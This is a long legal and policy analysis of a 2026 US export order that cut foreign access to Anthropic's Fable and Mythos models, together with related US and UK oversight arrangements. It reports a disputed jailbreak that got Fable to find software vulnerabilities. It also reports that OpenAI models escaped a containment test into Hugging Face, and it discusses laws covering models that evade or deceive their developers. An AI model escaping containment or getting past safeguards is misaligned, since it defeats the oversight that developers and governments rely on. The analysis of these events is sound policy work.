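A jailbreak gets a model to do something its safeguards should make it refuse. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, citing the Wall Street Journal, traces the order to a warning Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, gave the White House. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little obvious reason to invent a problem.

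David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest version of the government's case, which Rozenshtein (2026) summarises in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable, and the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic refused, and the government turned to export controls as a last resort. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

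Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, Fable found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. The company had tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours with the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. It conceded that somebody probably would find one eventually. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, no developer could release a new model.

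*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a security researcher who had seen the work and considered it defensive research rather than a jailbreak. One report suggested that officials had instead acted because they feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. That report relied on a single source, and Anthropic said the government had never raised the matter.

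Both sides accept that somebody got Fable to find software flaws. They disagree about how serious the flaws were and whether other models could have found them. Experts could have checked both points if the government had published its evidence. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in playing the matter down, and its statement does not mention the request to withdraw Fable that Sacks described. The government's motives were also open to suspicion. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and part of the resulting litigation was still pending in August, according to Fortune (2026). Rozenshtein notes that officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability.

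### The legal basis of the letter

The government did not publish the order, but Bloomberg did on 16 June. Lawyers could then compare it with the Export Administration Regulations and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute that authorizes them.

BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, which privately tells it that it now needs a licence for a transaction that did not need one before. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, sometimes as a first step towards a public rule. No earlier letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

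**15 C.F.R. 744.22** lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds some factual basis for such a risk in the models' reported hacking abilities. But the regulation concerns particular countries, and the order also covered Canadians and Germans. Commerce could answer that a Chinese intelligence officer can easily open an account through a company in Frankfurt. This would justify checks on customers in many countries, but it hardly explains a ban on Anthropic's Canadian engineers.

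Commerce also relied on 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which lets it set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. This provision supports the order better than the regulation on military intelligence does, because it is not limited to a list of hostile countries and expressly mentions informing a person that a licence is required. However, it applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with public comment. Commerce asked for comments on AI in general in 2018, but no such process for Fable or Mythos is publicly known.

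The word "technology" is another problem. The statute defines it to include information necessary to develop, produce or use another item. The regulations replace "necessary" with "required", which BIS defines more narrowly. A model that writes exploits might qualify as technology for making hacking tools, but Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not identify any item that Fable or Mythos was needed to make.

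Under the statute, an export is either sending an item out of the United States or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. The second kind is called a deemed export. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident. Under section 734.13 of the regulations, the release counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Commerce needed this rule to cover foreigners in the United States, but it applies only if using a model counts as a "release".

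Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Anthropic could plausibly have relied on section 734.7, which exempts widely disseminated software. This seems too optimistic. Like the EU's public-domain exemption, section 734.7 depends on people being free to pass the software on, and none of the hundreds of millions of people who could use Fable could copy it.

### What did Anthropic export?

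The order named the models but did not specify which part or use of them was the export. Rozenshtein distinguishes three possibilities: the weights, the dangerous answers a model can give, and access to the running model. In his article, published on 15 June before the letter was public, he called the government's legal framework "facially plausible". Later commentators who had read the letter were more sceptical.

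#### The weights

Model weights fit export law best because they are a file that a company can send abroad, and whoever receives it can run the model without the developer. Giving the file to a foreign engineer is probably a release of technology, as the Harvard Law Review essay accepts.

Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights would reach the company's foreign employees and perhaps any servers it rents abroad, but almost no users. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could also have barred some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards. Commerce did not limit the order to weights, however. Mayer Brown considers this the first time the department had treated a model itself as controlled technology.

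#### Dangerous answers

If Fable explains to a customer abroad how to build a controlled hacking tool, the explanation may count as "technology" under the regulations. The customer has received it, so the question of what counts as a release does not arise. It would not matter that a machine wrote the text, just as it would not matter whether an engineer sent it by email or post.

This reading covers a small share of what people do with a model, so it cannot by itself justify stopping, for example, a Canadian law firm from summarising contracts. Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were so unreliable that only blocking all foreign use could prevent the dangerous answers. Rozenshtein therefore thinks the legality of a blanket ban depends on how well the filters worked, which was the fact in dispute.

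The Harvard Law Review essay raises two objections. The first is that Commerce did not mention particular answers or the controlled items they related to. The second is that a user has only potential access to an answer the model has not yet written. BIS stated in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. Both objections seem right about the June letter, but neither would prevent a better drafted order that named the kinds of answers needing a licence.

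#### Access to the running model

Only this reading covers everything the order prohibited, but it is also the hardest to reconcile with BIS's earlier statements. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that letting foreigners use software or computing power over a network was not an export if they received no code or controlled technology. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026, and the cloud industry relied on them. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as an unprecedented application of export law to mere usage.

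Commerce's best reply is that access to a model can give away the technology, because a rival with enough access might reproduce much of the model's ability through distillation. Distillation means sending a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself had complained that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek did this with its models.

The Harvard Law Review essay answers with an analogy to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. By the same reasoning, access to a model does not become a release just because laborious copying is possible. The analogy works only for foreigners in the United States, because sending object code out of the country has long counted as an export. For users abroad, the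 advisory opinions are the stronger argument, because those users receive answers and no code of any kind.

Distillation also takes a very large number of queries. A provider can look for accounts that send that many, and a rule against bulk querying would deal with the problem without cutting off everyone else.

### An engineer, a user in Berlin and an attacker in Ohio

Suppose a French citizen on a temporary work visa maintains Fable's weights at Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Giving her the weights is a deemed export to France, so if they are a controlled item, she needs to be covered by a licence, although a French colleague with permanent residence would not. A rule about hostile intelligence services is unlikely to cover France, so Commerce would have to rely on its power over emerging technologies. If the visa holder only types questions into Fable, she learns no more about its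 weights than a customer does, and the case for requiring a licence is much weaker.

If a user in Berlin asks Fable to translate a letter, the weights stay in the United States and the German text that reaches Berlin is not controlled technology. This could be an export only under the access reading. If the user instead asked for a working exploit against a power company's control system, the answer might need a licence. But the 2021 exception for cybersecurity exports would cover many such answers to Germany, unless the provider had reason to know that the user planned an unauthorised attack.

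Finally, a US citizen in Ohio jailbreaks Fable and uses it to break into a local hospital's network. No foreign person is involved, and nothing leaves the country. The order mentioned "in-country" transfers, but the regulations define these as changes of user or use within a foreign country. Export law would apply if he sent the exploit to an accomplice abroad or worked for a foreign military intelligence service. Otherwise the government would have to prosecute him under computer-crime law after the attack.

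| Person | Weights are the export | Dangerous answers are the export | Access is the export |
|---|---|---|---|
| French engineer with the weights | Licence needed | Licence needed for controlled answers | Licence needed |
| User in Berlin | No licence | Licence needed for some controlled answers | Licence needed |
| US citizen in Ohio | No licence | No licence unless he passes the answer to a foreigner | No licence |

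The jailbreak that alarmed officials would have worked just as well for an attacker in Ohio. An attacker there lost access in June only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not require a general shutdown. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to evaluate whether they needed controls on users' nationality. If Anthropic had already had such controls, the attacker in Ohio could have kept using Fable while a hospital's security team in Berlin lost access.

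### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, an American litigation software start-up, built its product on Fable and had employees in Canada. On 23 June it sued the government in the federal court in Washington. It asked the court to annul the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026). Anthropic is not a party to the case, according to Traders Union's *Legion LegalTech challenges U.S. order that cut Anthropic model access*. Anthropic was still trying to settle the matter with the administration.

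Legion argues that Commerce exceeded its authority under both the Export Control Reform Act and the law on economic emergencies, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). The emergency law bars the President from restricting "informational materials", and Legion says Fable qualifies. The published letter cited the export statute, so this argument would matter mainly if the government turned to its emergency powers instead.

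Legion's claim under the Export Control Reform Act is stronger, since a court would have to decide what "export" and "release" mean. But the Act exempts Commerce's decisions from the general statute on judicial review of federal agencies. Legion therefore has to show that the department exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution, not just that the order was unwise or poorly explained.

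The government lifted the order a week after Legion sued, and no ruling on the order's legality has been reported. A judge may well dismiss the case as moot. The encryption litigation ended similarly after the government relaxed its rules and Daniel Bernstein lost his standing to sue. Legion could reply that Commerce might send another letter, and courts sometimes hear cases for that reason.

### The Remote Access Security Act and the November chip rule

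On 12 January 2026, five months before the order, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items. It went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still there in August, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*.

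Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power. In court, the bill would be modest evidence of that, because only one chamber has passed it and legislators sometimes confirm a power that an agency already has. BIS's three advisory opinions are more damaging to the government because BIS itself disclaimed the power in them.

If the bill became law, Commerce would have a much better basis for restricting the user in Berlin. It would still have to treat the model as a controlled item, and it would gain no power over the citizen in Ohio, because the bill concerns access by foreigners.

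In November, BIS did restrict one kind of remote access. Its rule requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, although it appeared under the bureau's name.

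The rule does not cover people who send prompts to a model. It depends on the export or transfer of a physical chip, so it does not treat remote access itself as an export. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule narrows the bureau's old position without entirely overturning it. The rule also deleted ECCN 4E091, so the American control list no longer has an entry for model weights.

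### The case for the order and the case against it

A government that learns that a public AI model can help people attack computer networks has few tools that work within a day or so. Congress had given no agency general power to recall an AI model. The Commerce Department could act by letter, and both models were offline within hours. The department relaxed the order in two weeks and lifted it in less than three, which is quick for an export control.

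Hoefer gives the best argument for restricting a model without waiting for proof that it gives attackers something new. A government cannot take back a capability once it has spread, so officials who must wait for proof may act too late. Proving this also requires detailed knowledge of every other model in the world, which an export agency may not have. Kimi K3, released the following month, was well behind the best American models at hacking, so the United States still had a lead to protect.

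Anthropic replied that blocking one model achieves little if attackers can get the same help from another. This is persuasive if Anthropic's account of the jailbreak is accurate, since GPT-5.5 remained on sale throughout. If the administration believed this level of ability was too dangerous to offer foreigners, it should have either restricted both models or explained why it considered Fable uniquely dangerous.

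Some of the harm fell on defenders. EU officials lost their promised access to Mythos 5, and Just Security reports that allied governments were already relying on Mythos to find flaws in critical systems. A British hospital without Mythos, for example, has one less way to find its vulnerabilities. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, called the order "baffling" because the same government had been loosening controls on chip exports to China. With more chips, a Chinese laboratory can train its own models.

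Anthropic did not object to government recalls in principle. Two days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a government power to block dangerous models after an independent assessment, with protection against political favouritism. The June order included neither the assessment nor the protection. Hoefer notes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests frontier models for the Commerce Department, but that no published standard specifies which test results should lead to which restrictions.

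On the public evidence, Commerce could probably have defended a licence requirement for sending the weights abroad, or for serving customers linked to Chinese or Russian military intelligence. A worldwide ban on foreign users was much harder to defend, because it depended on a new meaning of "release" and on facts the government did not disclose.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead use ECCN 0Y521, a holding category for items not yet on the control list, and publish the technical features that make a model subject to control. Every developer would then know the threshold, and officials would find it harder to single out one company. But the licence requirement would still apply only when a model reaches a foreign user or crosses a border, so an American using it in the United States would not need a licence.

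## Voluntary testing, defence purchasing and state law in the United States and Britain

The Commerce Department's June 2026 order that Anthropic cut off foreign users was an unusual use of compulsion. The US government normally learns about a frontier model before release because the developer agrees to show it, and Britain relies on the same kind of cooperation. Other compulsory powers serve different purposes. The Pentagon can set terms for its suppliers, and American states can make developers publish safety plans and report accidents. Apart from export controls, neither country has a law that lets officials keep a dangerous model off the market.

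### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before Commerce wrote to Anthropic. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several departments until 1 August to set up a review that works roughly as follows.

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of hacking ability.
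2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

The law firm King & Spalding describes the 30 days as a period before public release, but the order counts them from the release to partners. The public could therefore wait much longer than a month.

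The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that gave expert help with pathogens but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered, however dangerous it was.

According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a rejected draft from May would have allowed 90 days of government access, while some in the industry wanted 14 days. Developers also helped to shape the framework that followed. According to Data Privacy + Security Insider, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which returned joint edits.

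Under section 3(c) of the executive order, nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials cannot cite the section as a source of licensing power, but they can still use their powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. The export order of 12 June was therefore consistent with the wording of the executive order, though hardly with its spirit.

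The President could not have created a licensing system by this order because, as Just Security points out, he would have needed a statute, and the order does not invoke one. The order directs federal agencies and asks companies to cooperate. In July, the Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the scheme could miss important models if a major developer declined to take part, if officials defined "covered" too narrowly, or if the review was too short to find the risks.

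The order relies on criminal law to deal with people who misuse a model. It directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting those who use AI to break into computers. Unlike export law, this covers domestic attackers, but only after the attack.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

The government began to use this arrangement before the framework existed. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a few government-approved partners at first. This was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model in advance, since Anthropic's Fable was already on sale when Commerce acted against it. A person familiar with the matter said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had spoken to OpenAI's chief executive,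 Sam Altman, the day before, and wanted to ensure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

OpenAI agreed, and opened a preview to around 20 companies on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each company's participation, but OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that OpenAI had told the government who the participants were. OpenAI added that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept good tools from cyber defenders and others. It complied because it thought this was the surest way to release the model broadly within weeks.

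The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, then ran more tests, while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced that it would release the model to everyone two days later, a total delay of 13 days from the start of the preview.

Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that a source called this a "green light" from the administration. A White House official rejected the phrase, saying, "No such permission is required or granted."

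It is hard to tell what the delay achieved. OpenAI had rated Sol, the strongest version, below the top tier of its own cyber scale, and nobody has published what CAISI found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. Reports of the review cover customers' access to the model but not how OpenAI contained its models during its own tests. Later in July, OpenAI models, reportedly including Sol, broke out of one of those tests and into Hugging Face.

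### The unpublished framework

The White House confirmed on 3 August that it had finished the framework. The next day officials met more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Gao (2026) reports in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, published by the Chinese outlet Yicai, that only the companies at the meeting would see the details. Officials told them that the framework covered closed models, whose weights stay with the developer, and that the government would not test open-weight models under it for the time being. The framework therefore leaves out the models for which a check before release matters most, since nobody can withdraw published weights. The National Cyber Director, the Treasury Secretary and the Commerce Secretary shared the work, with no single department in charge.

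Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the group's complaint that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products, and which customers could have them, without oversight from Congress or the public. The government agreed in September to a process for handling the request but then declined to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

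The refusal came with an index of what the government was holding back, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes:

- the seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July;
- a draft executive order from May that includes a discussion of legal authority;
- 28 messages, nearly all emails, telling AI developers which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model.

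The messages run from 25 June, the day before the GPT-5.6 preview, to 17 September, so officials were still clearing customers more than two months after that model's public launch. The government argued that it could withhold the names because they came from confidential customer lists and because disclosure could cause grave damage to national security. No court appears to have ruled on these grounds.

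Democrats in Congress were still asking for the framework in October (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what outsiders do not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops a developer from sharing a model with foreign governments. The second question matters to the EU, whose cybersecurity agency waited five months for access to Mythos.

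The administration has since added to these arrangements without making them compulsory. On 29 September it announced another executive order and an accord with the industry, and the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). On 3 December officials and company leaders set deadlines for four of the accord's goals, including that the companies hire external safety auditors by the end of December (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). The accord is not binding, so a company that missed the deadline would face embarrassment and perhaps official displeasure, but no penalty under the accord.

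### Does this amount to licensing?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case for the claim in its title. Adam Conner, who works at the think tank and also wrote the Lawfare article on open questions, concedes that no single step created a licensing system but argues that the steps did so together. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models off the market. Two weeks later OpenAI, having seen what had happened to a competitor that resisted, accepted a request to hold back GPT-5.6. Conner also describes how a president could abuse the system, for example by clearing one political party as a trusted partner before an election and not the other. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, used the milder term "soft compliance" in comments to Yicai. In her view, a company has no real room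 to refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk.

The White House answers that companies decide when to release their models, which is legally correct. OpenAI would have committed no offence by launching GPT-5.6 to everybody on 26 June. A true licensing system would also publish criteria and make it unlawful to release a model without a licence.

But the threat behind the request was real, because Commerce could have sent OpenAI the same kind of letter it had sent Anthropic. Few companies would want to test the letter's legality while their newest product was offline. The threat would have been weaker against a developer that could verify its customers' nationality and keep selling to Americans.

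On balance, "de facto licensing" is a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6, and the messages to developers suggest that officials went on deciding who got early access. It is less certain that they have since controlled when models reach the public, because the evidence is one release and a secret document. The arrangement's informality also makes it harder to challenge than real licensing. A company that agrees to a White House request is subject to the same kind of official discretion that troubled the Ninth Circuit in *Bernstein*, but it has no refusal that it could appeal.

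### CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) dates from November 2023. Both institutes depend on developers for early access to models.

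In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with NIST that gave it access to major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include all frontier developers. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, noted that several other leading laboratories joined in 2026. It argued that this voluntary testing made a new law unnecessary, and warned that any compulsory checkpoint would become "a tool of political power" for later administrations. The events of June and July suggest that voluntary testing can also be used as a tool of political power.

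The institutes measure what a model can do under controlled conditions and how well its safeguards hold. In 2024 they ran their first joint test, on a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They examined its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and tried to get past its safeguards. Early access lets them run tests that outsiders cannot, such as AISI's Zero Energy test of a model with its safeguards switched off.

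Testers are less able to judge how people will use a model, how well its developer guards the weights, or what an internal model can do if it has not been disclosed to them. The developer also controls the timetable, so testers can report only what they find in the time it gives them.

Neither body can block a release, because no statute requires a developer to submit a model, wait for the results or act on them. An alarming test result from CAISI could presumably prompt another part of the Commerce Department to issue an export order. The British institute has no comparable route to enforcement. Britain has its own export controls, but most frontier developers are American and send their models from the United States. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets British ministers block the purchase of an AI company, but not the release of its products.

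Neither CAISI nor AISI appears to have gained statutory powers by early December 2026. Executive Order 14409 did not strengthen CAISI's position, since it gives the decision on covered models to the NSA and provides for NIST to be consulted through the Commerce Secretary. Bills in Congress would go further. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, for example, would require evaluation of certain AI models before deployment. In Britain, the Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to put binding rules on the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Two years later, Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions and found that AISI still had no statutory mandate.

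AISI's lack of power may help it, because developers share unreleased models and technical details more readily with a laboratory that cannot punish them. But the arrangement works only while developers want to cooperate, and those with something to hide have the most reason to stop.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The armed forces can influence developers by buying from them. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts, so that suppliers could not add their own limits.

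Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon replied that the law already governs surveillance and weapons and that a supplier should not have a veto over military operations. Anthropic argued that current models were too unreliable for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI can do with data the government may lawfully buy.

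The talks failed on 27 February. The President told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon for classified work at almost the same time.

Congress wrote the supply-chain powers to keep sabotaged equipment out of military systems. One of the statutes, 10 U.S.C. 3252, defines the risk as the possibility that an adversary might tamper with a system to spy on it or disable it. Anthropic was the first American company known to have been labelled a supply-chain risk, and the dispute was about contract terms rather than sabotage. Hegseth also declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, but the statute allows the Pentagon only to exclude a supplier from certain purchases for sensitive systems.

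Anthropic brought two cases in March because the Pentagon had designated the company under two statutes, and challenges under each go to different courts. Later that month, a federal judge in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the other statute while it considered that case. There seems to have been no final ruling in either case.

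Claude remained on sale to the public throughout the dispute, because the designation applied to purchases by the government and its contractors. A criminal could buy the same access in March as in January. The Pentagon complained that Claude had too many restrictions. Less than four months later, Commerce acted against the same company because it considered Fable's safeguards too weak. The two positions are compatible, since a government may want a capable tool for its own forces and fewer such tools for everyone else. But military purchasing therefore cannot replace a public safety rule, and may undermine one if a developer weakens its safeguards to win a contract.

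Purchasing terms can improve safety indirectly. The Congressional Research Service reports that NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of 5 June, requires the AI systems that national-security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A developer that met this requirement for the Pentagon might use the same methods in its public models, but the memorandum does not require it to do so.

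### The Defense Production Act

During the February talks, officials also threatened to use the Defense Production Act of 1950. Title I of the Act lets the President require a company to fill defence orders before other customers' orders. The government uses it for goods such as aircraft parts, and used it for ventilators during the pandemic.

It is doubtful whether Title I could have forced Anthropic to drop its two limits. Commerce's rules under the Act let a supplier reject a priority order for something it does not supply, and Anthropic could have argued that Claude without those limits was a different product. The Pentagon could have replied that it wanted the same model under a different contract. The government never carried out the threat, so no court considered the question. Either way, a Title I order would have given the military more access to Claude without reducing anyone else's.

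Title VII of the Act is more useful for public safety because it lets the government collect information about industry. President Biden used it in 2023 to impose a reporting duty on developers. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have made these reports quarterly, but had not finalised it when President Trump revoked Biden's order four months later. A future president could revive the reporting duty, though the doubts about its legal basis would remain. Even then, officials could use the power only to learn about a dangerous model, not to stop its release.

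### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also do one of the following:

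- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information publicly available elsewhere in similar form. It also excludes the federal government's lawful activities, so a military operation that uses a frontier model would normally fall outside the law.

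Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce these risks. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish a report with a summary of their risk assessments. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

The published framework must also cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks. California can therefore obtain information about a model used only inside a San Francisco laboratory. The EU could demand the same information only if it established that such use counts as "putting into service". The summaries are not public, however, and the state has to rely on what the developer tells it.

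Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. The legislature's original bill would have forbidden a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with the threshold set at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Amendments agreed with the governor removed the ban and replaced much of the text with California's, including its approach to catastrophic risk and internal use.

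| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| State body | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

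The summer's incidents show how high the thresholds are. When OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face, nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI might have had to report the breach on that ground, depending on what the models did to OpenAI's own controls.

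Neither law lets a state stop a release. If a developer published an honest report that its new model could compromise a hardened corporate network in a day, and followed its own framework, California could not forbid the launch. The fines are also small relative to the size of these companies. The laws mainly make a developer's promises enforceable, which the federal arrangements do not.

### Limits on what states can do

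Pre-emption limits American states as it does EU member states. Congress can override conflicting state laws or take over a subject entirely, either by saying so or by regulating it so thoroughly that it leaves the states no room to legislate. Congress has not passed a statute on frontier models, so there is currently little federal law that SB 53 could conflict with.

The Constitution limits state law in other ways. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law against companies that did business with Burma, because it interfered with the sanctions Congress had chosen. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), it struck down a California law on Holocaust-era insurance policies because it obstructed the President's diplomacy. If California barred developers from serving customers in China, a court would probably strike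 down the ban for similar reasons. A state also cannot regulate the federal government's own operations, so it could not tell the Pentagon how to use Claude.

A duty to publish safety plans is legally much safer, since it concerns the conduct of companies that do business in the state. Developers might still argue that it burdens trade between states, but in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the farmers it affected were in other states.

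### Attempts at federal pre-emption

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Later that year, an attempt to pre-empt state AI laws through the annual defence bill failed. On 11 December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025).

That order does not itself repeal any state law, which a president normally cannot do without a statute. It created a Justice Department task force to sue states, told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws. It also asked the President's advisers to seek legislation from Congress. Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that the final version limited what this legislation should pre-empt, after some Republicans joined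 the opposition to an earlier draft. The order did not deter New York, where Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

The White House published its national policy framework for AI in March 2026. By the summer, members of Congress were circulating a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers transparency and security testing for frontier models. A bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, was also pending in the House.

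The largest developers disagree about when federal rules should replace state laws. Yicai reports that OpenAI wants this to happen only after states such as California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that Congress could adopt as a national standard. Anthropic opposes pre-emption unless the federal law is at least as strong as the state laws. OpenAI's plan would spare developers from following fifty sets of rules. Anthropic's position guards against Congress abolishing the state duties without an effective replacement, a reasonable worry while federal testing remains voluntary.

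Congress does not appear to have passed any of these proposals by early December 2026. SB 53 therefore remains in force, and New York's law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

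## Which institution could oversee frontier models

Lawmakers could give the power to stop a dangerous model to one of five broad kinds of institution: a market or product regulator; an export-control agency; a defence, energy or intelligence department; a new independent agency; or an international body.

Five properties matter most in choosing a regulator. It needs legal authority to act before harm occurs. It needs access to classified knowledge, because many of the people who know which answers would help someone build a weapon work for governments. It should not also be responsible for promoting the industry. Companies need a way to challenge its decisions, and it needs some influence over models from other countries.

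| Home | Usual legal trigger | Classified knowledge | Independence from promotion | Appeal | Reach abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market regulator | Sale or supply | Usually little | Depends on its parent body | Courts | Foreign firms that sell in its market |
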